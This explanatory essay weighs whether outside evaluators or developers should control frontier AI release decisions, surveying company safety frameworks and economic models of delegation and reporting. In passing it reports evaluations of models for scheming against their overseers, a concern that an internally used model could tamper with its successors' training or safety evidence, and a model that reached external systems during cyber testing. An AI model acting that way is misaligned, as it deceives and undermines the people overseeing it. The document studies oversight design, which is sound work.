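# Whether independent evaluators or developers should control AI release decisions

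## Who tests a frontier AI model and who decides on its release

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Before one of these developers releases a new model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, and outside organisations often do too. Today the developer makes the release decision, which covers whether the model is released, when, to whom and with what safeguards. The outside testers supply findings. The alternative is to let the outside testers decide, so that a developer could not release a model they had rejected.

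Frontier AI models are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, answer a medical question or work through a long task with a web browser. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. An unchanged model can therefore lose that status as newer models improve.

A pre-release evaluation tests what a model can do, or is inclined to do, before people outside the company use it. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives two examples of evaluations of its o1 model. METR, a research nonprofit, gave the model tasks in autonomous work and AI research. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested it for scheming, which roughly means working covertly against the people in charge of it.

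Whoever decides on release has to interpret results like these. An AI agent's score depends on the model and on what OpenAI calls the harness, the setup through which a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A low score can come from a weak model or a weak harness. Anthropic (2026) has admitted that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. In February 2026 the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its danger thresholds, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

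A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties test results to safeguards and release decisions. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model could open up new routes to severe harm, its capability is Critical and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

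The developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a replacement for its current framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

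### What counts as a release

Release happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and automated systems use the model. Developers regard this as a risk in its own right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers, among other risks, the possibility that a model used heavily inside an AI company tampers with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Google DeepMind has required a safety review before large internal rollouts of models past certain capability levels since September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

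The narrowest form of release outside the company is to selected customers whom the developer has vetted, sometimes with looser safeguards. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Under general access, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but it stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can later tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The widest form is to let people download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and try to train the safeguards out of it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

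So the effect of a right of control depends on the stage it applies to. A right to block general access does not restrict internal use, and a right to withdraw a model achieves very little once the weights are public.

### One release, from first test to system card

At OpenAI, staff run the company's own tests on a new model and compare the results with the High and Critical thresholds. Outside evaluators also get access before launch. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. For its o3 model, it gave outside assessors early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and the final launch candidates. A checkpoint may behave differently from the model that customers eventually get, while a launch candidate arrives when the company is nearly ready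 to ship and a bad result is most disruptive.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, then reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, but has no further power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

OpenAI has one check above its executives, the board's Safety and Security Committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, and OpenAI (2025) has stated that the committee can delay a release until the company resolves the safety concerns. How firmly the committee uses that power is disputed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that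 state attorneys general obtained commitments on this kind of decision, and that safety is the narrow area where the nonprofit parent kept full control. The group thinks the early signs show too little oversight. Although it is arguing for a cause, it is right about who holds the formal authority.

The last step is the system card, which a developer publishes to describe a model's tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI says it reports outside evaluators' findings there "where possible and relevant", so the company decides which findings are relevant.

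The testing staff, outside evaluators, advisory group and leadership have now all handled the model, and a board committee can intervene. Only the evaluators come from outside OpenAI, and they have no vote. OpenAI describes the board committee as independent, but its members are directors of the company whose product they are reviewing.

### Who signs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, subject experts inside the company write a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models and assesses whether the benefits justify them. Colleagues criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on the risk assessment and on any deployment that follows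 from it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can choose some of the company's directors.

These reports appear every three to six months, so a model can come out between two of them. In that case, the developer relies on the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval of the individual deployment and on a system card. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the developer also publishes a separate analysis of its risks.

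The board and the trust have a real veto only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, in which case both must approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for a developer's argument that its model adds little danger because rival models already impose most of it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the trigger more broadly, as any decision that rests partly on marginal risk. Many decisions could fit that description without marginal risk playing a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making judgment calls on how to interpret the policy.

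Under the policy, external reviewers receive the Risk Report after the two executives have approved it and within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks for the reviewers' public comments within 30 days, and says it would like the external review to come before the board's. The policy requires a full review only when the report covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information, though the trust can ask for one at any time. The reviewers cannot delay a release, but they can publish their disagreement, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

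Google DeepMind's chain of approval is harder to describe from outside. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve it before general availability. That phrase doesn't identify who decides. Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the Substack newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

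### What Anthropic changed about pausing in February 2026

Until early 2026, Anthropic had the firmest stopping rule of the three. In its October 2024 policy, the company maintained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. If a test result crossed a threshold, Anthropic was supposed to improve its safeguards or halt.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that rule. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare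 for.

Anthropic replaced its old promise with conditional ones. In the current text it commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. A model qualifies if it passes the company's automated-research threshold, meaning that it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that AI-driven research has dramatically accelerated the field. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk and its own protections fall short of theirs. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances it thinks fit, but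 outside those two situations it no longer has the obligation that the old promise imposed.

The revision complicates the question of who should decide, because the same evaluation result can now justify a delay or a release depending on what Anthropic believes about its rivals. An outside evaluator who has tested one model may know nothing about that, so an evaluator's report settles less than it did under the old rule. Anthropic objects to being bound alone, but the same policy fairly plainly endorses outside control of the whole industry. It says the best way to put Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations into effect is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would determine which safety arguments are adequate.

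### What the outside evaluators can and cannot do

Three evaluators recur in accounts of pre-release testing. METR, a private nonprofit, says it researches what AI systems can do and what risks follow. The UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) is part of the British government, which said when it founded the institute in November 2023 that the institute was not a regulator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation replaced the American AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The Commerce Department then presented the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, working through voluntary agreements with developers. Neither government's founding statement included a power to block a release, and METR could get that power only from a developer's consent or a statute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not list any of the three as a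 signatory in the approval chains they describe. OpenAI says outside assessors provide evidence "helping to inform" its deployment decisions.

Evaluators also depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR and Apollo Research, observe that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

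The newest such contracts are unusually public. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It also counts these towards its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's role. Apollo examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and Transluce examines the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire helps to monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

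The terms, many of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the assessors some independence. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material but may not demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, and METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied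 that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz's sharpest complaint is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second assessment in early 2027, for which Transluce would receive, among other things, information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. So at present, an evaluator can work inside the company without learning how its findings affect those decisions.

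### Evaluator control and reporting

In all of this, the evaluator only reports its findings to the developer, who decides whether to release the model. Some findings also reach the public, which can embarrass a developer into caution, but the developer still decides. Under evaluator control, the evaluator's decision on release binds the developer. In practice, the evaluator would most likely have the right to veto a release but not to order one, since hardly anyone suggests that an outside body should force a company to release a model.

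Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly in firms and regulation. Their terms are useful here, though every application of them to AI is an inference. Suppose a homeowner asks a tree surgeon whether an old beech beside her house must come down. The homeowner is the principal, the party whose interests are the standard for judging the decision. The tree surgeon is the agent, the better-informed party who advises the principal or acts for her. Both want the house to stay standing, but the tree surgeon will be blamed if a tree he judged safe falls in a storm, and he gets none of the shade. Even if he is honest and judges the risk correctly, he would fell the beech at a one-in-fifty risk of collapse, while she would accept a risk of one in ten. The agent's bias is this difference between the decision he prefers and the one the principal would prefer with the same information.

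A client can ask a tree surgeon for his opinion and decide for herself, or she can let him decide. Economists call the second option delegation. An AI evaluator's role is roughly like the tree surgeon's, except that the developer also knows a great deal about its own model, and on some points more than any outsider.

If the beech leans over a neighbour's roof, the owner still enjoys the shade but the neighbour bears much of the risk, so the owner's one in ten is no longer obviously the right standard. AI releases look more like this case. The developer collects the revenue, while the harm from a serious accident or attack would fall largely on people who never agreed to the risk. The principal may therefore be the developer, if the question is how a company should organise its own decisions, or the public, if the question is what a government should require.

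An example with invented numbers shows how a release decision can depend on who makes it. Suppose a party gains *B* from a release that causes no serious harm and loses *L* from one that does. If the probability of serious harm is *p*, the party benefits on average from releasing when (1 − *p*)*B* exceeds *pL*, that is, when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). This is the party's release threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which it would still release. Suppose the loss is 19 times the benefit for the developer, 49 times for the evaluator and 99 times for the public, which bears the harm that the developer does not. Their thresholds are then 5%, 2% and 1%.

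This evaluator is more cautious than the developer but slightly more willing than the public to release a model. If the tests put the probability of harm at 3%, the developer would release the model and the evaluator would block it. Evaluator control would then prevent a launch the developer wanted and give the public the outcome it would have chosen. If the public is the principal, the developer and the evaluator are both agents, and reporting leaves the decision with the one whose threshold is further from the public's. The developer could instead be closer to the public's 1% threshold if its own were 1.5% and the evaluator were so afraid of blame that it blocked everything above 0.01%.

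## Handing over a single decision or asking for a report

In the examples so far, everyone agreed on the probability of harm and disagreed only about how much of it to accept. But the evaluator usually knows more about its tests than the developer does, so what the developer learns depends on what the evaluator chooses to report. An evaluator who thinks the developer is too keen to release has a reason to make the results sound worse than they are. The developer will expect this and discount the report. If the developer hands over the decision instead, the evaluator doesn't need to persuade anyone and can act on everything it knows, but it will choose the outcome it prefers.

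Economists have compared these two drawbacks in models of a single decision, assuming the tests are finished and the date is fixed. Applying these models to AI evaluators is again an inference.

### What a cautious evaluator can credibly report

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of a report that nobody can check. A better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending it, the receiver cannot verify it, and it binds nobody.

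Applied to AI, the decision is how tightly to restrict a release, on a scale from 0 to 1. The widest release the developer would ever think right, perhaps downloadable weights, is 0, and the narrowest, perhaps a dozen vetted customers, is 1. Given everything the tests show, the best restriction for the developer is some number θ on this scale. The evaluator knows θ, while the developer knows only that every value is equally likely. The evaluator wants a restriction of θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias, here towards caution. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the restriction chosen and the one it wanted, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

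The evaluator can't simply announce θ. If the developer took the announcement at face value, the evaluator would announce θ + *b*. A developer who knows *b* would subtract it, the evaluator would add more, and no exact figure would be believable. Crawford and Sobel showed that what survives is a coarse report, in which the sender says only which of several ranges θ lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in their proof that such reports exist, and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

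With *b* = 0.1, the evaluator can credibly say only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The developer then sets the restriction at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An evaluator who knows that θ is exactly 0.3 would like a restriction of 0.4, halfway between those two, so it is indifferent between them. If θ is lower, it prefers 0.15, and if θ is higher, it prefers 0.65. It therefore has no reason to lie about which range θ is in, although it would lie if asked for the exact value.

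The ranges are unequal because of the bias. A report that light restriction is enough narrows θ to less than a third of the scale, while a report that the model needs tight restriction narrows it only to 70%. So a reassuring report from an evaluator with a reputation for caution gives the developer more information than an alarming one.

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the general formulas. Each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it, and *N* ranges fit on the scale only if *b* is less than 1/(2*N*(*N* − 1)). Once *b* reaches 1/4 there is room for only one range, and the report says nothing. The developer's expected loss from an *N*-range report is

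1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The term 1/(12*N*²) is what the developer would lose if the ranges were all the same length. The rest is the extra loss that arises because the bias makes the ranges unequal. Both formulas assume that the two sides settle on the most informative report available. The model also allows an outcome in which the evaluator's report carries no information and the developer ignores it.

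### Dessein's case for handing over the decision

The loss from delegation is easier to calculate. The evaluator always picks θ + *b*, so the developer misses its ideal by *b* and loses *b*². *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for a report, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

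| Evaluator's bias | Loss from the best report | Loss from full delegation | Loss from delegation with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 (seven ranges) | 0.0001 | just under 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 (two ranges) | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 (no information) | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When the bias falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss from delegation falls a hundredfold, but the loss from a report falls only about ninefold. A small difference in preferences does little damage when the evaluator acts on it openly, but in a report it gives the developer reason to doubt every precise statement, so the developer loses much of the evaluator's knowledge.

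Reporting beats full delegation at a bias of 0.3, but only because the developer does slightly better by ignoring the evaluator and choosing the middle of the scale. Full delegation beats every informative report in this version of the model. With two or more ranges, (*N*² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the bias term alone is at least as large as *b*². The developer should keep the decision only when *b* is above about 0.29, where the evaluator's report is useless to it.

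The close result at 0.3 also depends on the evaluator being able to overshoot to restrictions tighter than 1, such as no release at all. If 1 already meant no release, full delegation would produce a loss of 0.072 and do better than the empty report.

Dessein's result depends on the strong assumptions that the developer knows exactly how biased the evaluator is, that the evaluator knows everything relevant, and that the developer has no information of its own. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites earlier work in which asking for a report is better than delegating when the size of the bias is uncertain. It also cites work in which either can be better, even for small biases, when the agent sees only one dimension of the problem, as does an evaluator who tests a model's hacking ability but knows nothing about its biological knowledge.

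People may also be more forthcoming than the theory predicts. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) paired people in a laboratory. One played a manager who had to pick one of three projects, and the other played a worker who knew which project was best. They wanted the same project in three of the four possible situations and had opposed interests in the fourth. The researchers varied how likely the fourth situation was. The manager could either decide after hearing a message from the worker, or rule out any projects she disliked and let the worker choose from the rest.

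Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it when they clashed. Their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibrium models predict. Managers who delegated imposed tighter restrictions when a clash was more likely, as the theory predicts, but whether managers delegated or listened had no significant, consistent relationship with how closely interests matched. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a modest share of trusting managers helps explain the informative messages, because such managers make it worthwhile for even a calculating worker to keep messages meaningful.

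Crawford and Sobel's setting is closer to AI evaluation if the evaluator always wants slightly more caution than the developer. If the two agree about most AI models but disagree sharply about a few, the experiment is the better guide, and reports are more useful than the table suggests.

### Why a cap helps

The developer can also let the evaluator decide within limits. In the model with the scale from 0 to 1, Jain and Roy confirm a long-standing result that the best limit is a single ceiling. The evaluator may choose any restriction up to 1 − *b*, and the developer's expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. (If *b* is 1/2 or more, the developer should leave the evaluator no choice at all.)

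With *b* = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.9. It has no effect while θ is below 0.8, because the evaluator then wants less than 0.9. When θ is between 0.8 and 1, the evaluator wants between 0.9 and 1.1 but has to choose 0.9. The developer's ideal averages 0.9 over that range, so the restriction is right on average, whereas without the ceiling it would always be 0.1 too tight. The average squared error in that range falls from 0.010 to 0.0033, which lowers the overall loss to 0.0087.

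With *b* = 0.3, the ceiling drops to 0.7 and limits the evaluator's choice in 60% of cases. The developer gives up a lot of information, but it still loses only 0.054, compared with 0.083 if it decides alone and 0.090 if it delegates without limits.

Banning options in the middle of the scale would hurt both parties. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, explains that such a gap leaves the average choice unchanged but makes individual choices vary more, because the evaluator has to choose an option on one side of the gap or the other.

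For AI, this ceiling is awkward because it removes the evaluator's strictest options, including the power to block a release, which evaluator control is supposed to provide. The ceiling arises because outcomes in the model are judged by the developer's preferences, and by that standard a cautious evaluator's worst mistakes come from being too strict. If the public is instead the principal and the developer is an agent who leans towards wide release, the same reasoning lets the developer choose freely among all but the widest releases.

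### Why a right of refusal can backfire

A developer that hands over a decision will probably want to keep a veto. In the arrangement Dessein studied, the agent proposes an action and the principal either accepts it or falls back on a default. For an AI release, the evaluator would propose the terms and the developer could refuse them. (This is the reverse of the evaluator's veto, where the developer proposes a release and the evaluator can block it.) Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict between the two parties' interests is extreme.

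A worked case shows why. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, give a method for constructing every equilibrium of this game. Take a bias of 0.1 again, and let the default be a restriction of 0.4. In the equilibrium that their method yields here, the outcome depends on θ as follows:

- If θ is below 0.3 or above 0.7, the evaluator proposes what it wants, θ + 0.1, and the developer accepts.
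- If θ is between 0.3 and 0.5, the developer gets its default of 0.4.
- If θ is between 0.5 and 0.7, the evaluator proposes 0.8 and the developer accepts.

The developer gains from the right to refuse when θ is between 0.3 and 0.5, because the default of 0.4 suits it better than the evaluator's choice would. It loses when θ is between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose θ is 0.55 and the evaluator proposes 0.65, the value it wants. If the developer accepted 0.65, an evaluator who knew that θ was only 0.45 would propose it too, because it prefers 0.65 to the default. So the developer has to refuse moderate proposals and accept only a drastic one. Its total loss is 0.0153, about 50% more than the 0.010 it would lose by giving up the right to refuse.

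Lubensky and Schmidbauer describe the same problem in medicine. A doctor who earns more from treatment recommends too much of it. Because the patient can refuse, the doctor also misdescribes the illness to avoid a refusal, and this can harm the patient more than the overtreatment.

Mylovanov restates Dessein's condition for this setting. Full delegation beats the right of refusal whenever the bias *b* is at most a third of the distance between the default and 1. With a default of 0.4, full delegation is better for any bias up to 0.2.

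The result has exceptions. In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, Marino (2007) found that a right of refusal can be better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict, if it deters the agent from proposing poor projects that he would otherwise carry out and such projects are likely enough. Lubensky and Schmidbauer traced the disagreement between Marino and Dessein to the two models' assumptions about how likely the different states are, and could reverse Dessein's ranking by changing those assumptions alone.

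Mylovanov shows that a right of refusal can do as well as the best cap if the principal chooses the default in advance. With a bias of 0.1, the developer would set the default at 0.9. In one equilibrium, the evaluator then proposes what it wants up to 0.9 and the developer accepts, so the loss is again 0.0087. A developer that wants candid proposals from a cautious evaluator should therefore make the default a narrow release, which is probably the opposite of its first instinct. If the default is the launch the developer had already planned, the evaluator has an incentive to exaggerate.

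*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) comes closer to the case of an evaluator with a veto. In it, one party wants to change the status quo and needs the approval of another, whose preferences it does not know exactly. Under conditions the economists call reasonable, the proposer's best plan is to let the other party choose anything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. By the same reasoning, a developer facing a veto would do better to let the evaluator choose how wide the release should be than to propose a single take-it-or-leave-it launch. The developer would give up most of its bargaining power but run less risk of outright rejection.

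In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei (2022) consider an agent whose preferences do not depend on the facts. If the principal is more risk-averse than the agent, her best arrangement is a veto, which in the simplest version of the model she uses only once the state of the world passes a critical threshold. A developer that wants to launch regardless of test results would be such an agent, with the public as the principal. Few developers are that extreme, but the closer a developer comes to this, the stronger the case for a simple power to stop it.

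### When the answer is yes or no

In many release decisions, the only options are to launch the model or hold it back. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen study decisions of this form, such as a bank deciding on a mortgage or a journal editor deciding on a paper. In their setup, a principal decides whether to accept a project that is either good or bad. An agent has imperfect evidence about which it is and gets an extra benefit if the principal accepts it. For a cautious evaluator, who leans towards holding the model back, the "project" is holding it back.

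The evaluator then recommends holding a model back whenever it would make that choice itself. The developer knows it would rather release some of these models, but it can't tell which. If the models that get warnings are dangerous enough on average, the developer does best to heed every warning, which gives the same result as letting the evaluator decide. Garfagnini and colleagues find that reporting and delegation are equivalent whenever the report is informative, which is always the case when the bias is small.

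This differs from Dessein's result because the developer cannot compromise. On a graded scale, the developer would respond to an alarming report with a milder restriction than the evaluator wanted, and the evaluator would reveal less because it expected that. With only two options, the developer either follows the recommendation or ignores it, so the evaluator gains nothing by being vague.

A developer that would release a model without advice ignores the evaluator's warnings if the evaluator is too biased toward caution, because the warnings then cover too many harmless models. In that case, reporting is better for the developer than delegation, which would let the evaluator block nearly everything. A developer that would hold the model back without advice always follows the recommendation, because it has no reason to doubt a cautious evaluator that recommends release.

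### When the developer has evidence of its own

The comparison so far assumes that the developer knows nothing except the evaluator's bias. Real developers also test their own models, and Garfagnini and colleagues find that having such information strengthens the case for asking for a report rather than handing over the decision.

In their model the principal now gets a signal too, and she can delegate after seeing it. If her evidence is very strong either way, she decides by herself. She hands over only the uncertain cases, so the agent infers that her evidence was inconclusive. When the agent can say only "accept" or "reject", reporting and this selective delegation are again equally good. If the agent can send three or more messages, reporting is better. A developer with mildly reassuring results of its own might release after a weak warning and hold back after a strong one, but it can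 do that only if the evaluator's report distinguishes the two.

They also looked at a rule under which the project goes ahead only if both parties vote for it. The principal does worse under this rule than with reporting, because the agent votes less carefully when he knows she must also agree. The rule closely resembles an evaluator's veto, but the agent in the model is too keen to accept. The result therefore fits an evaluator who is eager to approve releases and doesn't show what happens with an overcautious one.

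The principal can gain by committing in advance to how she will use the advice. If she promises to give her own evidence less weight than she will later want to, the agent may apply a higher standard before recommending acceptance. A safety framework that fixes beforehand how test results will count is roughly this kind of commitment, though a weak one, because the developer can rewrite it. Even when the principal can commit, handing over the decision unconditionally is never optimal in the paper's main example, because it ignores what she knows.

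An evaluator that controlled the release decision could still use the developer's knowledge, but the developer would have to report it. A developer that wants to release has reasons to shade its report, so the cheap-talk problem would return with the roles swapped.

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, gives an exact condition for delegating a yes-or-no decision. In her model, a principal sees a public prediction and either acts on it or passes the case to an agent with private information, as when a child-protection agency automatically takes up reports with high risk scores and leaves the rest to a social worker. The principal and the agent each have a threshold probability at which they would switch decisions, and Xu calls the range between the two thresholds the disagreement interval. Delegation makes the principal strictly better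 off if and only if the agent's two possible findings would put the probability on opposite sides of that interval.

Take the earlier thresholds of 5% for the developer and 2% for the evaluator, and suppose the public evidence puts the probability of serious harm at 3%. The developer would release on that evidence. Whether it should hand over the decision depends on what the evaluator's private test could show:

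- If a clean result would lower the probability to 1% and a bad one would raise it to 12%, the developer should delegate. The evaluator would release after the clean result and block after the bad one, and the developer would agree with it both times.
- If a clean result would lower it only to 2.5%, the evaluator would block the model whatever it found. Delegation would amount to a ban.
- If a bad result would raise it only to 4%, the evaluator would block a model that the developer would still want to release, and the developer would be better off deciding alone.

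The test must therefore be able to move the probability by more than the width of the range in which the two parties disagree. Xu also finds that better information can make delegation worse for the principal, here the developer. Suppose the public evidence puts the risk at 1.5% and the test is too weak to change the evaluator's decision, so the evaluator approves the release. If the test improves just enough that a bad result raises the estimated risk to 4%, the evaluator starts to block models that the developer would have released.

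Xu compares delegation with deciding on the public evidence alone, and doesn't consider asking the agent for a report. Her condition therefore establishes when the evaluator's private knowledge is worth the loss of control. It doesn't show that the developer has to give up control to get that knowledge. Where Garfagnini and colleagues' equivalence holds, a recommendation would work as well as delegation.

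### Whose payoff counts

All of these results measure success by the principal's payoff, so when the developer is the principal, they leave out the effects on people outside the company. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this omission makes.

Suppose a safe release brings the public a benefit of 1 and a harmful one brings a harm of 9. A release with a probability of harm *p* is then worth 1 − 10*p* to the public on average, so the public's threshold for release is *p* = 0.10. The developer gets the full benefit but bears only a third of the harm, or 3, so its threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The evaluator bears the whole harm but gets credit for only a quarter of the benefit, so its threshold is 0.25/(0.25 + 9), or about 0.027.

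Suppose also that a new model's risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the tests reveal it fully to everyone. The developer releases models with risks between 0.10 and 0.25, which the public would want held back. The evaluator blocks models with risks between 0.027 and 0.10, which the public would want released. In either case, the public's expected loss relative to a decision made at its own threshold is five times the square of the gap between that threshold and the decision-maker's.

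| Who decides | Release threshold | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bearing a third of the harm | 0.25 | 0.1125 |
| Evaluator credited with a quarter of the benefit | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Developer bearing two thirds of the harm | 0.143 | 0.009 |

When the developer bears a third of the harm, the public loses about four times as much under developer control as under evaluator control. If stricter liability or fear for its reputation made the developer bear two thirds, the public would lose more under evaluator control. The two losses are equal when the developer bears about 53% of the harm.

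The ranking also depends on how risky the models are. Suppose instead that every new model's risk is between 0 and 0.10. The public would want them all released, and a developer with a threshold of 0.25 would release them all. The same evaluator would block nearly three quarters of them, and the public would lose 0.27 per model out of an average value of 0.50. The developer's excessive tolerance for risk does harm only when a model's risk falls between the public's threshold and its own. On these numbers, evaluator control would be a bad policy while models are fairly safe and would become a good one as they get more dangerous, even if nobody's incentives changed.

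Nobody has measured thresholds like these for real developers or evaluators, and they depend on what actually drives each side's bias.

### When the developer can check the evidence

Evaluators can support their claims with transcripts, code and a working attack. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with an older approach in which information is verifiable, so agents can withhold it but cannot lie.

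On the graded scale, this overturns Dessein's comparison. Take a bias of 0.1 and suppose the developer responds to silence by assuming that θ is 0.5. An evaluator who can prove that θ is 0.8 will do so, since it wants a tighter restriction than 0.5. It will also prove that θ is 0.1, because 0.5 would then be too tight even for a cautious evaluator. It stays silent only when θ is between 0.3 and 0.5. Silence therefore means that θ is about 0.4 on average, and a developer who realises this will respond with 0.4. An evaluator who can prove that θ is 0.45 will then want to disclose it too. The argument repeats until the developer treats silence as a sign that the model needs no restriction, at which point the evaluator discloses everything. The developer learns θ exactly and loses nothing, compared with a loss of 0.010 under full delegation and 0.0087 with the best cap.

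The argument works only if the developer knows that the evaluator has evidence to disclose. If the tests might have been inconclusive, the developer can't tell whether a silent evaluator is withholding evidence or has none.

In AI testing, some findings are much easier to verify than others. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a test network, the developer can check the finding by rerunning the attack. A finding that the model *can't* do this is harder to check, because the evaluator may have used a weak harness or given up too early. Overall judgments about risk, which Anthropic says have become more subjective, are even closer to cheap talk. In an intermediate case, evaluators can make false reports but suffer consequences for doing so. An evaluator that would lose its reputation over an invented finding is probably in this position. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite Kartik's result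 that such consequences can make reports more informative and reporting more attractive relative to delegation.

For a yes-or-no decision, the power to check matters less than one might expect. With the earlier thresholds of 0.25 and 0.027, and risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, suppose that only the evaluator knows the risk. It can prove its results when the risk is below 0.027 and say nothing otherwise. When it says nothing, the average risk is about 0.51, so the developer holds the model back. The evaluator always gets the decision it wanted without lying, and the public loses 0.027, just as it would under evaluator control.

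If the developer sees all the results, it releases every model with a risk below 0.25, and the public's loss rises to 0.1125. Full disclosure always helps the developer, but in this example it hurts the public, because the developer had been cautious only because it didn't know the results.

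## How control over release affects the amount and quality of testing

In most of the theoretical models of a single decision, the evaluator already knows the risk, but finding it out takes money, staff time and access to the AI system. An evaluator may skip an expensive test if it expects the developer to overrule it, or if it can block any system it likes. Who has the right to decide therefore affects how much anyone learns about a system. Applying the theoretical models below to AI is again an inference.

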